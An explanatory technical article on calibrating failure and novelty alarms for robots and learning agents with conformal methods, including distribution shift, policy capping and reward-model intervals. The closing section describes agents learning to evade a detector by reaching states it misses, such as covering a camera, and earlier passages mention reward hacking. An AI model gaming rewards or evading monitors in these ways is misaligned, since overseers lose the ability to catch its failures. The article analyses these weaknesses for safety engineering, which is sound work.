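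The researchers calibrated on seven ordinary runs with a target false alarm rate of 15%. The rank rule would set the threshold at the highest of the seven runs' peak scores, which a new ordinary run has a 12.5% chance of exceeding. Over 32 random splits of the ordinary runs, the detector raised false alarms on an average of 12.1% of ordinary runs and caught an average of 95.1% of the nine failures. Results varied a lot around these averages, and a threshold set at the highest of seven peaks has a 13% chance of giving a true false alarm rate above 25%.

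The conformal guarantee doesn't require a useful score, so even random scores should have kept the false alarm rate within the target. In this study, random scores raised false alarms in 45% of ordinary runs. Ward and colleagues attribute mismatches between the target and measured rates to the small number of runs.

### Constant thresholds and time-varying bands

Ordinary scores change during a run, so a constant threshold can miss faults. Suppose the average score rises from 1 at the start to 5 at the end, and scores seldom differ from the average by more than 1. A constant threshold has to be near 6, so it misses a fault that lifts an early score from 1 to 4. A time-varying band catches that fault, because its limit at each step is the average score for that step plus a margin. To keep the guarantee for whole runs, the engineer finds each calibration run's largest deviation from the average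 and applies the rank rule to those deviations.

The band has two drawbacks. It needs some runs to estimate the average and others to set the margin. If an engineer split ten runs evenly, five would remain for the margin, and the lowest possible target would be 1 in 6. The band also needs runs that follow a common timetable, as does the correction for each step in the six-task study. Römer and colleagues give the example of a robot that grasps an object only on the second attempt and is behind schedule from then on.

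*Robot-WATCHDOG* (Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret, 2026) uses a band with a detector that tracks the positions of named objects and the robot's hand. The detector's score adds up how far each of these strays from the nearest demonstrated path and how much the objects' combined movements differ from the usual pattern. The detector can catch a cup in the wrong place relative to a plate, even if the arm moved normally.

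Their main results use very loose tolerances, from 80% to 95%. A tolerance of 80% permits false alarms in four out of five ordinary runs. At 5%, the band flagged between 0.2% and 3% of ordinary steps, but the tolerance applies to whole runs, so a per-step rate can't confirm that it was met. They also use the plain percentile instead of the corrected rank, and warn that "the nominal level should be read as indicative".

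The table compares the designs. "Stepwise" is a third FIPER threshold, which sets a separate limit for each step and has no guarantee for whole runs. FIPER measures times from the start of the episode, as a share of the maximum episode length.

| Robot and threshold | Calibration runs per task | Target | Failures detected | False alarms | Average time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical robot, wrist camera, constant | 19 | 5% of runs | 95.6% of runs | 2.5% of runs | 0.98 s after onset |
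| Surgical robot, wrist camera, band | 19 | 5% of runs | 87.5% of runs | 0% of runs | – |
| FIPER, constant | 10 or 50 | 1–10% of runs | 59% of runs | 13% of runs | 45% |
| FIPER, band | 10 or 50 | 1–10% of runs | 72% of runs | 16% of runs | 47% |
| FIPER, stepwise | 10 or 50 | No guarantee | 91% of runs | 35% of runs | 30% |
| Data-centre robot, constant | 7 | 15% of runs | 95.1% of runs | 12.1% of runs | – |
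| Table setting and waste sorting, band | Tens | 80–95% of runs | 75% of steps | 9% of steps | – |

Neither kind of threshold is better in general: the band caught more failures than the constant threshold for FIPER and fewer for the surgical robot. When Huang and colleagues tested the action-entropy score on the surgical tasks, switching from a constant threshold to a band lowered the detection rate from 29.4% to 10.0% and raised the false alarm rate from zero to 17.5%. Bands seem to help most with scores that naturally grow during a run. On waste sorting, Rolland and colleagues tested a score that compares the shape of the path so far with demonstrated paths. The correlation between its alarms and the real faults was 0.19 with the best single threshold and 0.55 with a band.

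FIPER's best overall results come from the stepwise threshold. It gives earlier warnings and catches more failures, but it also raises a false alarm in more than a third of successful runs. Römer and colleagues suggest this threshold might suit surgical assistance, where a late warning is dangerous, better than warehouse work, where a person would have to check every alarm.

### Wear, drift and changed conditions

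Exchangeability fails if the robot or its surroundings change after calibration. Suppose peaks are normally distributed and worn joints later raise each one by one standard deviation. With a threshold at the highest of 19 earlier peaks, the average false alarm rate rises from 5% to about 23%, even though every run still succeeds. A change that lowered the scores would reduce false alarms, but the alarm would also miss more failures.

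Ward and colleagues write that the guarantees "do not strictly hold for deployment data" because of "changing environment conditions, operator behavior, hardware wear, or sensor drift". They recommend adaptive calibration or refitting for long deployments. Ho, Ginting and colleagues (2026), in *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection*, likewise warn that thresholds from earlier data "may no longer reflect deployment conditions" for a four-legged robot that reads gauges at industrial sites. They collected all their videos within one month, so they could not test the effect of years of wear.

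Huang and colleagues likewise describe their false alarm guarantee as "depending on exchangeability with future successful rollouts". Real tissue varies more than their synthetic models, so a hospital would need new calibration runs. The median peak was 2.2% to 8.4% lower in the policy's own successful runs than in the operator's demonstrations, so a threshold set on the demonstrations would tend to be too high for the robot. A retrained policy would also need new calibration runs.

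### Missed failures and harmless changes

Conformal calibration uses only ordinary runs, so it can't limit how many novel states a detector misses, and even a detector that never raises an alarm meets every false alarm target. Huang and colleagues adapted the uncertainty score from the data-centre robot to their world model by measuring the spread of 16 sampled predictions. With the wrist camera, the adapted score raised no false alarms but caught only 4.1% of the failures. The original score had caught 95.1% on the cable task, so a good result on one robot is weak evidence that the method will work on another.

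Some novelty is also invisible until the robot acts. In one FIPER task, a robot folds a rope into a pretzel, and the researchers sometimes rotated the rope about its own axis, which changes how it bends. The first images look normal, and the difference appears only after the robot has put down one end and the rope springs back. No threshold on those first images could have given a warning.

The alarm may also respond to harmless novelty. In the FIPER block-sorting task, the robot succeeded in 89% of 100 ordinary runs and in 57% of 300 runs with altered blocks or boxes. A perfect novelty detector would flag exactly the 300 altered runs, catching 129 of the 140 failures but also stopping 171 of the 260 successes. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, conclude that for modern general-purpose policies a shift in the inputs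 "is not, by itself, a reliable indicator" of failure. Ward and colleagues give changed background colours as an example of a harmless shift that could trigger their alarm.

Whether a change is harmless depends on the task. Huang and colleagues count an extra needle in the surgical scene as a failure, and their wrist-camera detector caught it in all ten runs. Rolland and colleagues count an extra object on the table as a harmless distraction, and their detector is built to ignore it by tracking only listed objects. That avoids many false alarms, but the detector would also ignore a dangerous object that nobody thought to list.

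Calibration is also difficult for an agent with a designed reward, because someone has to decide which runs are good enough to use. In the robot studies, people could check whether the needle was in the gripper or the cable was in its socket. If the robot vacuum cleaner's engineers instead chose the runs with the most reward, they would set the threshold partly from runs in which it dumped dust, and the alarm would probably miss that behavior.

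## When the agent's new policy changes the data the threshold was set on

An agent's own training can make a calibrated threshold unreliable, as can worn joints and other outside changes. Each time the agent updates its policy, it visits a different mix of states, and the old threshold may work poorly on them.

Take a delivery robot that moves fast on 10% of its steps and slowly on the other 90%. Its detector raises a false alarm on 40% of fast steps, because fast motion is harder to predict, and on 1.1% of slow ones. The false alarm rate per step is

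0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 1.1% ≈ 5%

After more training, the robot moves fast half the time. The detector, the threshold and the physics are the same as before, but the rate becomes

0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 1.1% ≈ 21%

### Weighting the old data

The engineer could collect fresh runs and set a new threshold, but the robot would have to make those runs without a reliable alarm. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) shows how to reuse the old data instead. The method weights each old score by the likelihood ratio, which is how often the new policy produces such a state divided by how often the old one did. Here the weight is 0.5/0.1 = 5 for a fast step and 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 for a slow one.

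Among 1,000 old steps, 100 are fast and 900 are slow. Weighting each fast step by 5 and each slow step by about 0.56 gives each group a total weight of 500. About 40 fast steps and 10 slow ones exceed the old threshold. Their combined weight is 40 × 5 + 10 × 0.56 ≈ 206 out of 1,000, which correctly predicts the 21%. To get back to 5%, the engineer raises the threshold until the steps above it have a combined weight of 50, for example until only the ten highest-scoring fast steps remain. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) illustrates this correction with two groups of this kind. The correction works under covariate shift, where the mix of inputs changes but each kind of input behaves as before.

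The new threshold depends on very few steps. *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) warns that weighting reduces the effective sample size and makes the results more variable. By a common rule of thumb, (Σw)²/Σw², the 1,000 weighted steps are equivalent to about 360 unweighted ones. A higher threshold also misses more real novelty. An engineer who knows that speed is the cause can do better by setting separate thresholds for fast and slow states, each at 5%, which keeps the overall rate at 5% whatever the mix of speeds.

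Neither remedy works in states the old policy never visited, where novelty is most likely. If the robot never drove on ice, the likelihood ratio for an icy state has a zero denominator, and there are no scores from icy states to weight.

The weighted method runs into trouble well before that point because it also gives the new state a weight and treats its unknown score as infinite. If that weight exceeds 5% of the total, the threshold becomes infinite too. With 1,000 old steps, this happens in any state that the new policy visits more than about 53 times as often as the old one did. An infinitely wide interval is a fair expression of ignorance when the method is used to predict a number, but an alarm with an infinite threshold never sounds. The engineer therefore has to add a rule that counts an infinite threshold as an alarm, and the 5% limit on false alarms then no longer holds.

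The ratio is also hard to calculate for a robot, because the frequency of each state depends on the environment as well as the policy. The engineer knows how likely each policy was to choose each action, but weighting a whole run means multiplying the ratios of those probabilities across every step. If the new policy makes every action in a 200-step run 5% more likely, the run's weight is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000, so a few runs can determine the threshold by themselves.

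### Data that shaped the policy

Under ordinary covariate shift, the new inputs don't depend on the old data. In reinforcement learning they do. The robot now moves fast because its earlier fast runs earned high rewards. *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem* (Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues, 2022) calls this feedback covariate shift. Its main example is an engineer who measures some proteins, trains a model on the measurements and uses it to choose the next protein to make. Her data determine which protein she makes but don't affect how brightly any given protein glows.

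Fannjiang and colleagues correct the weights by working out, for each old data point, which design rule would have resulted if that point and the new one had swapped places. This generally requires training a very large number of models. They also describe an option that takes much less computation, which is to keep the calibration data out of training. Given the trained model, the problem is ordinary covariate shift. For the delivery robot, this option means setting aside some runs before each update.

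An agent usually updates its policy many times, and Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, extended the theory to repeated updates. The weight of each observation is now the probability that it came last, given all the observations but not their order. Consider one slow step and one fast step, one from the robot's old policy and one from its new policy. The probability of "old slow, new fast" is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and that of "old fast, new slow" is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The fast step therefore came from the new policy with a probability of 0.45/0.50, or 90%. (With feedback, the new policy would also depend on what the old one had found.)

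Twenty observations have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders, so the practical version considers only the last few updates. In simulated protein design with a neural network, considering the last three or four updates kept the share of correct intervals at the target for all ten rounds, while simpler methods fell below it. Some intervals were infinitely wide, which Prinster and colleagues could avoid by limiting how far the agent's choices shifted.

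### Capping the policy

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, make that limit the main tool. Instead of adjusting a threshold to suit the new policy, they restrict the new policy until its risk is acceptable. They start with a safe policy π₀ whose average loss is within a tolerance α, where the loss is a number from 0 to B for whatever the user wants to avoid. Given a new policy π trained for reward, the agent follows

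capped policy(a | x) ∝ min(π(a | x), β π₀(a | x))

Here x is the situation, a is an action and β is the cap. Before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1, no action can be more than β times as likely as it is under the safe policy.

Suppose the delivery robot chooses its speed afresh each time, each false alarm is a loss of 1, and the tolerance is 10% per step. With β = 2, the values are 0.2 for fast and 0.5 for slow, so the robot moves fast 29% of the time and its false alarm rate is 12%. With β = 1.48, it moves fast 23% of the time and the rate is 10%.

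To follow the capped policy, the robot uses rejection sampling. It draws an action from the new policy, always accepts "slow", accepts "fast" 30% of the time, and draws again after a rejection. This also works for text and proteins, where the possible actions are too numerous to list and rescale.

To choose β, the program starts close to zero, where the capped policy is the safe one, and raises β in steps. At each value it estimates the average loss from the weighted old data and adds a reserve in case the next action brings the worst possible loss. It stops before the total exceeds α. With 100 old steps, the reserve in the robot example is about 2 percentage points, so the program would choose a cap somewhat below 1.48.

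The reserve and the upward search are there because choosing the boldest policy that looks safe tends to favour policies whose risk the data happen to understate. Prinster and colleagues prove that

average loss ≤ α + max(α, B − α) × ε

where ε is the average relative change in the cap when one observation is replaced by another. If α is 10%, B is 1 and ε is 0.05, the limit is 14.5%.

The cap handles new actions much better than new situations. If the safe policy never takes an action, the cap is β × 0 = 0, so the capped policy never takes it either. On the first icy road, the cap keeps the robot close to what the safe policy would do on ice, but the calibration data contain no evidence that this is safe. The guarantee assumes that the frequency of each situation stays the same. That is reasonable for a program answering unrelated questions, but a robot's actions affect which situations it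 meets next. Treating a whole run as one action would bring back the weights of 17,000.

The guarantee also covers only the specified loss. A vacuum cleaner whose loss counts only collisions could stay within its tolerance and still suck up a child's sand picture.

### Medical claims, measurements and molecules

In the medical test, Prinster and colleagues split a language model's answers into separate claims and removed those with low confidence scores. Their method kept the share of false claims among the remaining claims at or below every target and retained at least as many true claims as the alternative methods did. Because no policy changed, the test evaluated only their new rule for choosing a threshold and is not evidence about feedback.

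The active learning test did involve feedback, because a program chose which measurements to add to its own training data. The datasets covered robot arms, aerofoils and healthcare use. Without the cap, the program tended to choose unusual records, which an artificial constraint was likely to forbid. The cap held violations at the 20% target while the program's predictions improved, in some cases becoming more accurate than those of the unrestricted program.

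In the molecule design test, a small language model proposed sequences of 32 symbols, and an artificial test function scored them in place of a laboratory. Without a cap, more than 80% of the proposals soon broke the function's rules. The cap limited that share, and tolerances above 60% gave slightly better final designs than no cap, probably because the program wasted fewer attempts. A 60% tolerance is acceptable when a failure wastes only one evaluation, but it would be far too high for a robot near a staircase.

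### From average risk to probable risk

Like the false alarm guarantee for the surgical robot, these guarantees limit only the average risk over possible calibration sets, so an engineer with an unlucky set may exceed her target. In *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*, Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026) set the stricter goal of limiting to δ, such as 10%, the probability that the chosen policy's risk exceeds α.

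The method estimates how far its risk estimates might fall below the true risk. It multiplies each observation's contribution to the error by a random number, adds up the results for each candidate policy and records the largest total. It repeats this many times and uses a high percentile of the recorded totals as a safety margin. The agent may use a candidate only if its estimated risk plus the margin is within the tolerance. Otherwise, the agent returns to the safe policy.

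Guo and colleagues also use a new approximation for the weights. They make a table with a row for each policy and a column for each observation, where each entry is the probability that the policy would take the observed action. They then rescale the rows and columns in turn until each adds up to 1, and read the weights from the last row. For the slow and fast steps above, this gives a 75% probability that the fast step came from the new policy, but the exact probability is 90%. This example is extreme because it has only two observations, and the errors were small in the researchers' own tests.

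In a simulated breast cancer task that began with 50 cases, the version with the new weights but no safety margin kept missed cancers below the 4% limit from the start, while the other methods needed more data to do so. The version with the margin had the lowest risk on this task, on stock selection and on a set of safety questions. Only the cancer and stock tasks involved feedback, because the policies for the safety questions followed a fixed sequence.

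The stricter guarantee holds only in the limit, as the rounds of data accumulate, whereas the guarantee for Conformal Policy Control holds for any amount of data if the weights are exact. An agent in its first few rounds with a new policy can't rely fully on either guarantee, since exact weights soon require too much computation.

### Moving the threshold after each error

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, need no likelihood ratios. They developed their rule for prediction intervals, but it carries over to alarms. The threshold is set so that a share α_t of the calibration scores lies above it, and after each ordinary step

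α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t)

where err_t is 1 after a false alarm and 0 otherwise. With a target α of 5% and their step size γ of 0.005, a false alarm lowers α_t by 0.00475 and a quiet step raises it by 0.00025. Nineteen quiet steps therefore balance one false alarm, which is a rate of 5%.

After the delivery robot speeds up, α_t has to fall from 5% to about 1%. If the false alarm rate falls linearly with α_t, the rule closes 95% of the gap in about 150 steps. A larger γ would close it faster but make the threshold less stable. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) lists several later methods that address this tradeoff.

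Gibbs and Candès prove, without any assumption about the data, that after T steps the average error rate differs from the target by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (Tγ)

In this example, the limit is 19 percentage points after 1,000 steps and takes about 19,000 steps to fall to one point. It applies only to the average, so the errors may come all at once, just after a change. In the 2024 active learning tests by Prinster and colleagues, this rule lost coverage within 70 steps, but their weighted method kept it.

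The rule also requires checking, after each step, whether there was an error. Gibbs and Candès tested it on stock market volatility, where the next prices show whether an interval was wrong. During the 2008 financial crisis, intervals with a fixed error level failed for the mortgage company Fannie Mae, while the adaptive ones stayed close to their 90% coverage target.

Someone has to check a robot's alarms to label which ones are false. If nobody does, and the program just adjusts the threshold to keep the total alarm rate at 5%, then on a long stretch of new terrain it will raise the threshold until 95% of the steps there trigger no alarm. Even with perfect labels, the threshold is corrected only after a mistake. That is acceptable if the robot stopped for no reason, but not if it has already driven into lava.

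*Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts* (Huang, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar rule to control a simulated car on a motorway. A network predicts how close the nearest vehicle will be three steps later, and the rule adjusts a safety margin around the prediction as the true distances become known. When the predicted danger plus the margin passes a limit, the car switches from a fast policy to a cautious one. The guarantee assumes that the agent can always retreat to conditions where its predictions improve, for instance by slowing down.

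The researchers trained the policies at 20 to 30 metres per second and then allowed higher speeds. The table gives the average number of seconds until a collision or the 40-second limit.

| Policy | 20–30 m/s | 20–40 m/s | 20–50 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast policy alone | 33.6 | 19.4 | 13.3 |
| Trained with the margin as an input | 32.2 | 25.0 | 20.1 |
| Trained with the margin as an input and a penalty for a large margin | 33.2 | 13.1 | 13.3 |
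| Switches to the cautious policy | 38.7 | 37.8 | 34.9 |

The switching car was by far the safest, though it drove at only about 24 to 25 metres per second. The penalty was meant to keep the car in familiar conditions, but at speeds up to 40 metres per second, the car with the penalty crashed sooner than the car without it. Huang, Sharma and colleagues suspect that the agents never learned what to do when the margin was large because it was always small during training.

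### A reward interval after training

Feedback also affects designed rewards that come from a reward model. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, the reward model predicts an interval for each score as well as the score itself. In one example, a user asks for a brief tip and a language model writes four answers. The reward model gives 20 to a long one full of buzzwords and 8 to a helpful one, and the average is 9. Ordinary training would reinforce the first and discourage the second. The method multiplies each answer's influence on training by

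signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance)

and estimates the noise from the width of the interval. If the long answer's noise variance is nine times the signal variance, its influence falls to a tenth.

The researchers calibrate the intervals once, before this training begins, on a fifth of the preference data. Their proof that 90% of intervals contain the true score assumes that new answers are exchangeable with the calibration answers, but training is meant to change the answers. Suppose the intervals contain the true score for 92% of concise answers and 52% of padded ones, and 5% of the calibration answers are padded, so 90% of the intervals are right overall. If training makes 60% of the answers padded, only 68% are right, although neither the reward model nor the intervals have changed.

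After training, the 90% figure still describes the old answers but is no longer guaranteed for the new ones. Wide intervals may still indicate doubtful scores, and the paper has good evidence that they do on data like the calibration set. On the half of the test answers with the narrowest intervals, the reward model explained 54.3% of the variation in human scores on one dataset and 98.5% on another, compared with 52.7% and 95.5% for the best alternatives. The abstract also credits the method with reducing reward hacking, but the reported experiments only test predictions on fixed data. The researchers warn that the data may shift during training and propose recalibrating along the way.

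Recalibrating the threshold would require people to score answers from each new policy. Reweighting the old answers by the ratio of their probabilities under the new and old policies is unpromising. A text's probability is a product over its words, so the ratios become very large, as they do for a 200-step run.

### Training against the alarm

Subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the detector flags a state can teach the agent to stay where the reward was tested. But training then favors policies that reach states the detector classifies as familiar, even when those states are novel.

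Suppose a detector catches 95% of novel states, and an agent has 20 ways to exploit a fault in its reward, each earning the same reward through a different novel state. If the detector's misses are independent, there is a 64% chance that it misses at least one of those states. Training with the penalty then steers the agent towards a missed state, and the detection rate on the states it actually visits could be close to zero. Covering the camera is one such exploit if the detector gives blank frames a high density. A penalty on disagreement in a reward-model ensemble has the same weakness, because training with it favours answers that every member overrates.

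None of the methods above corrects this, because they control false alarms or a loss that someone can observe, and a missed novelty is neither. Recalibrating on the new policy's runs could make the problem worse by adding the exploited states to the data treated as ordinary. It is safer to keep the detector out of training and use it only to stop the finished agent. Even then, engineers who retrain the agent until the alarms stop are selecting for agents that exploit the detector's blind spots.
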